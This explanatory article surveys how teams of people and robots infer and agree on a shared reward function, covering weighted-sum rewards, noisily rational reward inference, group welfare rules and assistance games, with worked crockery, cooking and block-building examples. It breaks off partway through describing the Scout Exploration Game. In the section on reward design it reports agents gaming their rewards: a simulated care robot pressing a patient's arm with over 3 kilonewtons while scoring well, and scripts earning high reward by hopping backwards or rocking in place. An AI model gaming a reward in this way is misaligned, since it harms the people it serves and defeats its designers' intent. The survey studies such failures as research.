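# Working out a shared reward function in teams of people and robots

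## What a shared reward function is, and why a team may have to work one out

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. A robot that plans or learns by reward tries to maximize the total of those numbers over time, so the reward function determines its goal. "Robot" here means any artificial agent that acts for or with people, whether or not it has a body. A team of people and robots works best when its members pursue the same reward function, but often nobody can write that function down at the start. Research on how a team can work one out draws on reinforcement learning (machine learning in which agents learn from rewards), human-robot interaction, and social choice theory (the mathematics of group decisions).

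### Rewards, features and weights

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands, what it is holding and which shelf is empty. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as speeding up or putting down a plate. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. People who supply a reward function can therefore steer a robot without dictating each movement. This matters in a busy home because instructing every action does not scale, as Patel and Chernova argue in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026).

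Most researchers in this area write the reward as a weighted sum:

R = w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature, a measurable aspect of the outcome, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. Suppose a robot can carry crockery to the dining table using one of three plans. The features are speed and care, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana has weights (0.9, 0.1) and Ben has weights (0.2, 0.8).

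| Plan | Speed | Care | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Ana and Ben agree about what each plan involves. They rank the plans in opposite orders because their weights differ.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) give three reasons for using a weighted sum. It keeps the computation manageable, people can read it, and designers can build nonlinear effects into the features. If breakages rise steeply above a certain speed, the designer can include that in the measure of care. Shi and Knox also point out that only the direction of the weights matters, so weights of (9, 1) would give Ana exactly the same preferences as (0.9, 0.1). The choice of scale is harmless for one person, but it causes trouble once a robot has to add up the rewards of several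 people.

### Why writing the reward down is hard

Shi and Knox break reward design into steps. The designer first asks why each stated wish matters until they reach a fundamental goal. For example, a car passenger who asks to avoid tolls probably wants a cheap trip. The designer then looks for a quantity that measures that goal. Trip cost is easy to measure, but passenger discomfort is harder, and if the designer settles for a stand-in, the robot may be able to score well on it without making anyone comfortable. After that, the designer still has to set the weights.

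Even specialists find the last step, setting the weights, difficult. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simple simulated spacecraft, so that the reward matched an expert's preferences between pairs of landings. Five of them saw only the total reward their weights gave each example landing, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test runs. The other six also saw a running score of how well their reward agreed with the expert, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the groups were small and the standard errors were about 20 percentage points. But the task clearly took a lot of work. Participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times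 without it, even though this was a toy problem and they were given the features.

Published reward functions have similar problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight sanity checks on reward functions from earlier research on self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws. Language models can now write reward code, and their rewards typically outperform hand-written ones, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods on simulated robots. Most of the resulting rewards are again weighted sums. But a high score did not guarantee the behaviour that people wanted. One simulated robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of a 300-kilogram load.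 In tests of walking and crawling, two simple scripts earned high rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Only two people, both of them authors, rated how natural the learned policies' behaviour looked, so the ratings are weak evidence in close cases, though clear failures such as the hopping can be judged without them.

Showing the robot what to do leaves gaps as well. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a nearby laptop varies. The person may not care about the distance, or may care but be unable to attend to everything at once. The demonstrations fit both explanations equally well.

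### Who knows the reward

In the most studied case, only the person knows the reward. Ana knows that she is in a hurry, and the robot has to find this out while it helps her. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) treats this situation as an assistance game, in which the person and the robot share one reward function that only the person knows. To teach the robot well, Ana must keep track of what it currently believes. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, suggest that a robot could make this easier by explaining its current estimate of the features and weights.

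Sometimes the robot has information about the reward function that a person lacks. Suppose it has instructions that breakages count heavily tonight because the plates are heirlooms, and a visiting helper doesn't know this. The robot then has to explain it to the helper. Sanneman and Shah cite a technique by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) in which a robot infers a person's reward function from the person's actions and then explains what seems to be missing from it.

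The person and the robot may also each know part of the reward function. Ana may know how much speed is worth this evening, while the robot has the owner's figure for the cost of a broken plate. Neither can score the three plans alone, but together they have all the information they need.

Disagreement between people is harder to resolve, because information does not remove it. Ana and Ben could know each other's weights exactly and still want different plans. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot with several principals, meaning people on whose behalf it acts. The robot pursues a score for the group and each principal pursues a private one, so the game is no longer fully cooperative and people have a reason to exaggerate. One person and one robot can also want different things. In the experiments of *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences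 on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the person and the robot each have their own reward, so there is no single true reward to discover.

Negotiation here means any exchange of proposals, feedback, explanations or concessions through which a team settles the reward it acts on. Haggling is one form. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a gentler one, a game in which robot scouts propose plans to a user, justify them using their current estimate of the user's values, and revise that estimate after feedback. This counts as negotiation because the exchange decides what the team will do, even though the robots have no interests of their own to concede.

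### Inferring a reward from a choice

A robot that lacks the weights can estimate them from what people do. This is reward inference, and it needs a model of how people choose. Researchers commonly assume noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people usually, but not always, pick the option with the higher reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing option c as

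P(c | R) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that was open to the person. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best one.

The robot also has a belief, which is a probability for each reward function the person might have. After each choice the person makes, the robot updates this belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each reward function by the chance that someone with that reward function would have made the choice, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

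Suppose the robot watches a stranger pick Fast. It knows the stranger has either Ana's weights or Ben's, and it starts with equal odds and assumes β = 5. Under Ana's weights, the exponentials for Fast, Middle and Careful are about 90.0, 12.2 and 1.6, so the chance of picking Fast is 90.0/103.8, or 0.867. Under Ben's weights, they are 2.7, 12.2 and 54.6, so the chance is 2.7/69.5, or 0.039. The equal starting odds cancel, and the probability of Ana's weights rises to 0.867/(0.867 + 0.039), about 0.96. A second pick of Fast would raise it above 0.99. If the stranger had picked Middle instead, the probability would have fallen only to 0.40, because both Ana and Ben are fairly unlikely to choose a compromise.

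Real systems rarely have just two candidates. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep a belief over the whole range of possible weights, and their robot asks people to compare the two movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. The crockery robot would learn more by asking "Fast or Careful?" than "Fast or Middle?" because the answer separates Ana's weights from Ben's more sharply. At β = 5, someone with Ana's weights answers "Fast" to the first question 98% of the time, and someone with Ben's weights does so 5% of the time. For the second question, the figures are 88% and 18%.

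Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula applies to much more than answers to questions. A demonstration is a choice among all the movements the person could have shown. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to stop it rather than let it finish its plan, and even a row of aligned shoes by the door is evidence of what the household wants. The formula's weakness is that it depends on the set of options, which the robot often has to guess. If someone had blocked the careful route and the stranger could choose only between Fast and Middle, then seeing Fast would justify a probability of 0.83 for Ana's weights instead of 0.96.

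The value of β matters just as much. With β = 1 instead of 5, the original observation raises the probability of Ana's weights to only 0.66. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a robot that wrongly assumes a person's demonstrations are rational and so infers the reward poorly. A robot that has learned a suitable β can expect poor demonstrations and ask for comparisons instead. Standard methods keep β fixed, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it so that judgements that probably reflect a bias count for less.

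Researchers disagree about whether a better β is enough. People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that a model that cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover an unknown reward from that behaviour. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a noisily rational model with a learned β can approximate many known biases. A learned β helps a robot decide how far to trust a choice, but it cannot represent every error. If Ben always picks Fast because he underestimates how often plates break, no positive β makes his behaviour likely under his real weights, and the robot will wrongly conclude that he strongly values speed.

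### One score for several people

Suppose the robot has learned both sets of weights correctly and must carry the crockery once, for Ana and Ben together. A modest first test is whether a plan is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for someone and worse for nobody. A clumsy plan with features (0.4, 0.4) fails, because it would be worth 0.4 to each of them and both would prefer Middle. But Fast, Middle and Careful all pass, since any switch among them makes either Ana or Ben worse off. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) notes that Pareto optimal options always exist but need not be unique, and here the test gives no way to choose among the three.

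To choose, the robot needs a social welfare function, a rule that combines several people's rewards into one score for the group. Three common ones are the utilitarian rule, which adds the rewards; the egalitarian or worst-off rule, which takes the lowest one; and the Nash product, which multiplies them.

| Plan | Sum | Worst-off | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | **1.1** | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 1.0 | **0.5** | **0.25** |
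| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The sum favours Fast because Ana gains more from speed than Ben loses. It does not depend on how the rewards are spread. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which a world where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 scores the same as one where everybody has 0.5. The other two rules do depend on the spread, but a single person can greatly change their results. If Ben valued only care, Fast would be worth 0 to him and would score 0 under both rules, however many people like Ana stood to gain.

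These rules belong to one family, the generalized p-means. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses this family to study robots and other agents that serve many stakeholders. For N people with rewards x₁ to x_N, the score is ((x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p). At p = 1 this is the average, which ranks plans as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the Nash product does, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Small changes in p can produce very different policies. In the crockery example the choice changes from Fast to Middle at about p = 0.6, and Ana and Ben are unlikely to have a reason to think 0.59 is fairer than 0.61.

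The scale of the weights is arbitrary, but it can change which plan the sum and the worst-off rule favour. Doubling all of Ben's values changes none of his preferences, yet the sum then favours Careful. Multiplying them by five makes Ana the worse off under every plan, so the worst-off rule favours Fast. The Nash product favours Middle whatever the multiplier. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) makes the same point about the price of anarchy, a measure of how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. Rescaling one player's rewards changes this measure if it uses the sum but not if it uses the product.

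*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) makes a more formal case for the product, citing a 1979 result by Kaneko and Nakamura. They showed that the product is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, anonymity (swapping people's names changes nothing) and continuity. When these conditions are stated in everyday terms, the sum satisfies them too. The case for the product over the sum depends on a further premise, that no one's unit of reward has special standing. The product also has a weakness of its own, because it needs an agreed zero. If 1 is added to each of Ben's values, the product switches to Fast, while the sum's choice stays the same.

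Ana's and Ben's weights each add up to one, which puts them on a common scale by convention. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use the same convention for 30 simulated users and report all three kinds of welfare. For the worst-off rule, they average over the least satisfied 30% of users so that one unusual person does not decide the result. Their users are scripts with known weights. With real people, treating one person's 0.5 as equal to another's would be a judgement about fairness that measurement cannot settle.

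Engineers can also make such a judgement without noticing. A common method pools comparisons from many people and fits a single reward to them with the noisily rational model, as if everyone shared one reward and their answers differed only by random error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey about language models, explains that with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the reward, this procedure ranks options by their Borda score, an old voting measure of how often an option wins against a randomly drawn alternative. If Ana and Ben each compare every pair of plans without error, every pair splits one vote to one, and the fitted reward gives all three plans the same score. The comparisons record which plan each person preferred but not by how much, so they don't show that Middle is the compromise. If a third person ranks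 the plans as Ana does, Fast gets the highest score.

Choosing the plan with the highest sum or product of members' scores requires a central planner, which *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) contrasts with turn-by-turn bargaining among self-interested players. The planner needs everyone's scores before it can start. In most teams, members have only habits, half-formed wishes and instructions, and the robot has to work out the scores from these while there is work to be done.

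## Assistance games, in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistance game its standard mathematical form. The paper starts from a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning, an older method of reward inference that treats the person as an expert who acts as if the robot were not there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher of coffee-making. The older method does not account for a person who stops to show where the spare supplies are, or a robot that asks what the steam button does, though both would help the robot learn.

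### The game

An assistance game has the following parts, which mathematicians list together as M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the crockery example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Where Ana, the robot and the plates are |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the person and to the robot | Lifting a stack, clearing a path, waiting |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The chance that a fast turn breaks a plate |
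| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ | The possible weights on speed and care |
| r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players receive | Speed and care, weighted by θ |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities of states and of θ | Equal odds on Ana's weights and Ben's |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much a plate delivered later still counts |

Play begins with a random draw from P₀, which fixes the starting state and θ. Only the person sees θ, but the robot knows P₀ and so starts with a belief about θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot can base its actions on everything it has seen so far.

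Because Ana and the robot share the same reward, the designer does not have to add a bonus for teaching or for learning. Ana and the robot both score better when the robot learns what she wants, since it will then carry the plates that way.

### Why an expert demonstration is a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-move game about making office supplies. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

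Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that expects expert behaviour then concludes that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This loses 0.02 on the person's own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

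The same arithmetic shows when the person should depart from expert behaviour. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and the mixed choice is worth 51. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A pure expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes demonstrations are expert therefore gives people a reason to demonstrate differently.

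Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulation, using 500 random reward functions on a grid. In their example, the expert path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teaching path visited both areas of high reward. Robots that learned from teaching paths lost significantly less reward when they later acted alone, whether the reward had 3 features or 10. They did best when they expected the demonstrator to be somewhat noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path.

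### Turning two players into one planner

Finding the best pair of policies is easier in an assistance game than in problems where both agents hold private information, because θ is the only private information. When both agents hold private information, each may have to reason about everything the other has seen, and general algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but does not see θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "lift the big stack if you want speed, and clear the path if you want care". The person applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from the resulting action. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process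 (POMDP), the standard planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. It has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The team can therefore play optimally using just the current state and the robot's belief about θ, without the full history.

The reduction describes the best a team could do if both members agreed on a plan before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. To work with people, a robot needs a model of how they actually choose.

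### Pedagogic people and pragmatic robots

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* takes its model from research on how people teach one another. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A pragmatic robot expects this and interprets the actions accordingly, much as a listener hears "some of the plates are clean" and infers that others are dirty. Each turn has four steps:

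1. The robot acts, and the person sees its action aᴿ.
2. The person gives each possible reply aᴴ a value Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the best total reward the team can expect after it. Here b is the robot's current belief, so the value includes the benefit of correcting that belief.
3. The person picks a reply by noisily rational choice, with probability proportional to exp(β·Q).
4. The robot uses these probabilities to update its belief. On its next turn, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

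The calculation is circular because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the reply, and that interpretation depends on Q. The solution is to work backwards from the end of the task, looking at each step for a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

In one example, a person wants soup but the robot believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot that interprets actions literally, as if the person were ignoring the robot's beliefs, learns too little from the wait, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the goal must be soup.

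With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooks the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the older method. The rates are 100% and 71% with a perfectly rational person, and only 29% and 24% with a very noisy one (β = 1). These are computed solutions in which the person behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts, so they show how much teaching could help, but not whether people teach this way.

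There can also be more than one solution. Suppose a person has a red button and a blue button and wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. The person could press red to ask for the red object, but using red to ask for the blue object would also work, provided both sides adopt that convention. People usually settle on the obvious convention, and a robot would need to find the same one.

### Removing an exponential cost

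The coordinator's problem is still too large for most games. A rule for the person assigns one action to each possible θ, so there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| rules, and the planner has to evaluate every pairing of a rule with a robot action. In a kitchen with two ingredients, where each player can prepare either one or wait, the person has 9 possible rules if there are two possible recipes, 27 if there are three, and 729 if there are six.

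Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this factor. A Bellman update is the step in which a planner, working backwards, values a state using the values of the states that can follow it. By the time the planner reaches a given step, it already has the robot's response to every action the person might take. Since the person knows θ, the planner can calculate the person's best action directly and has no need to search through rules. The value of a robot plan in state s, where s now includes θ, becomes

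α(s) = R(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α′(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′, and α′ is the value of the plan that the robot follows after seeing aᴴ. The planner now chooses only among the robot's actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the change does not affect the solution.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new update took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new update solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The new update also works when people choose imperfectly. Instead of taking the maximum over aᴴ, the planner averages over the person's actions using any choice model that depends on their values, including noisily rational choice.

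Faster planning let Malik and colleagues examine what good play looks like. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich, which needs meat and bread, or soup, which needs meat, bread and tomatoes. A person who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would waste a turn for someone working alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the goal is not soup.

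Teaching also made simulated teams more robust. With four recipes, teams in which the person taught prepared the right one more than 90% of the time, even when that person's choices were noisy. Without teaching, teams succeeded about 70% of the time if the person was rational and about 40% if the person's choices were noisy.

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They reported encouraging signs that people do teach and that a robot trained to expect teaching makes better use of it, but they called the study very preliminary. The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not, so the pilot leaves open whether people would teach a robot unprompted.

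### One round of reasoning, and the risk of reading too much into an action

Even with the faster update, a robot usually cannot plan over all its possible future beliefs while it works. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which it does not have to. In the paper's block-building example, two blocks are already in place, and the person and the robot each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

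Suppose the person wants A but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wants A would always do this, and that someone who wants B would do it half the time, since either position suits B. Its belief in A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person had started on top, the robot would have added a side block and also completed B. The person has no move that produces A. In general, the literal robot's belief cannot rise above 2b/(1 + b), where b is its starting belief in A, which is below one half whenever b is less than one third.

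The remedy takes one extra round of reasoning. The robot imagines a person who knows that they are dealing with a literal and slightly erratic robot:

- After a side block, the literal robot is unsure of the goal. With its own noise level set to 1, it adds another side block 34% of the time.
- After a top block, it is certain of B and makes the wrong move only 12% of the time.
- A person who wants B therefore does better to start on top, with an expected score of 1.76 against 1.32.
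- A person who wants A still does better to start at the side, with 0.68 against −0.24.

The two goals now call for different first moves. A robot that reasons this way treats a side block as evidence for goal A. If it assumes β = 5 for the person, its belief in A rises from 0.2 to 0.71, and that belief approaches certainty as β grows.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own distinguishing actions and the person can use them without penalty. In such games the calculation takes time proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. They call the resulting robot corrigible, meaning that the person can correct it whatever it believed at the start. They tested the method computationally on the block example, without real people.

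A pragmatic robot may see a message where there is none. A person who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build A. The chances of building the right shape are given below for perfectly rational players and a starting belief of 0.2 that matches how often people want A.

| | Person teaches | Person ignores the robot's beliefs |
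|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

On these numbers, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a different reason to prefer it: it responds more to what the person does, which leaves the person more in control. The literal robot gets its 80% by always building B, so someone who wants A will never get it, however well they understand the robot. With the pragmatic robot, people can learn to get either shape.

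### A person who cannot read the robot's belief

This teaching depends on the person knowing what the robot currently believes. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* assumes that the person can calculate the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and treats any mistakes as noise in the person's choices. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaced this assumption with an explicit estimate of the robot's belief. Its method, PFHDP, gives a simulated person 100 "particles", each a complete guess at that belief. After every step, PFHDP updates each guess as the robot would update its own belief. It then gives more weight to the guesses that made the robot's latest action likely, and draws a new set of 100 in proportion to the weights. The simulated person uses the new set to decide what to teach next.

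Li and colleagues compared PFHDP with three earlier algorithms in a cooking game and a grid game, averaging ten runs of each. In the cooking game, PFHDP gave the robot the strongest belief in the person's true preference. It also earned the highest average reward in the larger kitchens (8 recipes and 5 ingredients, or 10 recipes and 6 ingredients). In a separate test, the person's estimate came to match the robot's belief after about 80 steps at β = 10, 140 steps at β = 5 and 260 steps at β = 1, but never settled at β = 0.5. Although the match came sooner at β = 10 than at β = 5, the robot ended up less sure of the true preference. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people take fewer actions that teach the robot.

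The experiments used only simulated people, and the method relaxes the assumption on one side only. When the robot updates its own belief, it still uses that belief in place of the person's estimate of it, as if the person could read it exactly. The simulated person also took the robot's actions into account only when the algorithm being tested used a joint value for both players' actions, so the simulated people's behavior may explain some of the difference in results. Even 80 steps is a long time for a person to spend working out the robot's belief.

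### AssistanceZero and 10^400 possible houses

Until recently, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with about 10^400. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each can hold one of ten block types (including air). The goal θ is the finished house, which only the person can see. Each action that brings the building closer to the goal earns 1 point, and each that takes it further away loses 1.

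PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places wrong blocks and loses points, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It trains a neural network with four outputs:

- which actions look promising
- how much reward to expect from the current position
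- which type of block belongs at each location
- what the person will do next

A tree search then uses these predictions to simulate possible futures before the assistant acts. The design follows AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, except that AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, while AssistanceZero has to predict the reward and the other player's moves.

The assistant also needs a realistic partner to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and used the recordings to compare eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which predicted actions nearly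 as well and built at about the same pace as people.

With this model as its partner, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, which is how developers first fine-tune chatbots, built 3% and cut the actions only to 241. With a simpler partner, the best version of PPO built 7% and AssistanceZero built 27%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, so AssistanceZero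 was clearly rated above the imitation-trained assistant. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a person corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others like them, which impressed participants.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant. The approach also doesn't need to assume that people teach, because the assistant learns to respond to people as they behave in the recordings. However, the model of the person stays fixed during training, so the training doesn't prepare the assistant for people who change their habits once they get to know it.

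### Guarantees when preferences change between rounds

Laidlaw and colleagues show that their method works in one game but do not prove how close it comes to the best possible play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove guarantees of this kind for a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the person sees the current θ, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

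They measure performance by assistance regret. This compares the reward the team actually earned with the reward it would have earned by using the best fixed pair of policies from the start, chosen with hindsight. For a factor α between 0 and 1 and T rounds, the regret is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward actually earned)

Their algorithms run in reasonable time and achieve α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, with regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, although halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, regret grows as the square root of T, so halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

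The factor 0.63 comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is like a menu with one response for each action the person might take, and in every round the person picks the item that best suits the current θ. Each new item adds less as the menu improves, and efficient algorithms can guarantee 63% of the best possible value for problems with this property. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

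The proof also suggests that the person should rarely change how they signal, while the assistant should adapt quickly when they do. But the guarantee holds only if the person follows the algorithm written for them, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report no experiment with people. The assistant must also observe the reward it earned after every round. In the original game it can infer the reward only from the person's actions, so in practice someone would have to supply ratings.

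### If the goal changes, or the person is unsure of it

The standard game assumes that θ never changes, so a robot that relies on it can be slow to notice a change. Suppose the crockery robot has seen someone choose Fast ten times, and the person then adopts Ben's weights and starts choosing Careful. With β = 5, each Fast multiplied the odds in favour of Ana's weights by about 22, and each Careful now divides them by about 49. The robot needs to see eight Careful choices before it rates Ben's weights as more likely than Ana's. If it allowed a 5% chance of a change before each choice, a single Careful would raise the probability of Ben's weights to about 0.73. But it would be misled just as easily if someone who still had Ana's weights chose Careful once by mistake.

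Some recent work allows for changing goals from the start. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) considers a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick to do household jobs such as opening a cabinet. It writes the goal as θₜ, where t is time, so that the goal can change. The robot works out which goals are likely in the current scene, infers which one the person has in mind and blends its own help with the joystick commands, which can override that help. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change in every round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can depend on what has happened, as ordinary preferences often do. For example, Ana may value carefulness more after the robot breaks a plate.

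Both approaches still assume that the person knows the goal at each moment, although people outside the laboratory are often less sure. The experiments with people do not test this assumption, because Malik and colleagues told their participants which recipe to make, and Laidlaw and colleagues gave theirs a particular house to build.

A person's uncertainty about the goal makes the game less realistic and also undermines the methods for solving it. The reduction to one planner works because θ is the only private information and the person has all of it. The faster Bellman update works because the planner can calculate what a fully informed person would do. Neither method works if the person is still finding out what they want, or if the robot has private information of its own. With several principals, there may be no single θ to find. Even if Ana is the only principal, she cannot signal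 weights she has not settled on. She may need to react to a few plans before she knows what she prefers, so the robot must be able to propose them.

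## The Scout Exploration Game, in which robots propose, explain and revise

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Scout Exploration Game, in which three robot scouts suggest routes to a human commander and explain their reasons. The scouts infer what the commander wants from the routes the commander accepts and rejects. Teaching in an assistance game depends on the person knowing what the robot currently believes, and the scouts' explanations are meant to provide that knowledge.

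### The map and the weights

The scouts start in the bottom right corner of a map of 20 by 20 tiles and must find a safe path to the top left. A tile stays hidden until a scout comes close enough to observe it. On the way, the team can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles and collecting gold bricks. The goals conflict, since a detour to a gold brick takes time.

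The team's score is a weighted sum of the four. Yuan and colleagues call the weights a "value function", but the weights work like Ana's and Ben's and add up to 1. Only the commander's screen shows them. The researchers wrote seven sets of weights. Four have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and one counts everything except the gold.

The commander sees the map as the scouts reveal it, but cannot steer a scout or send it the weights. The commander can only accept or reject each scout's proposal, which allows eight possible replies per round. Yuan and colleagues limited communication this way because people's needs are often too varied to program in advance, and because people and machines may represent the same task differently.

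Yuan (2022) points out in *Communicative Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that covers the same game, that each side starts with information the other needs. The scouts can observe the map, and the commander knows the weights. But the scouts share the map as they go and have no goals of their own, so the weights are the only part of the reward that anyone has to infer. In this respect the game resembles an assistance game.

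### One round

Each round has six steps:

1. The scouts observe nearby tiles and update their picture of the map.
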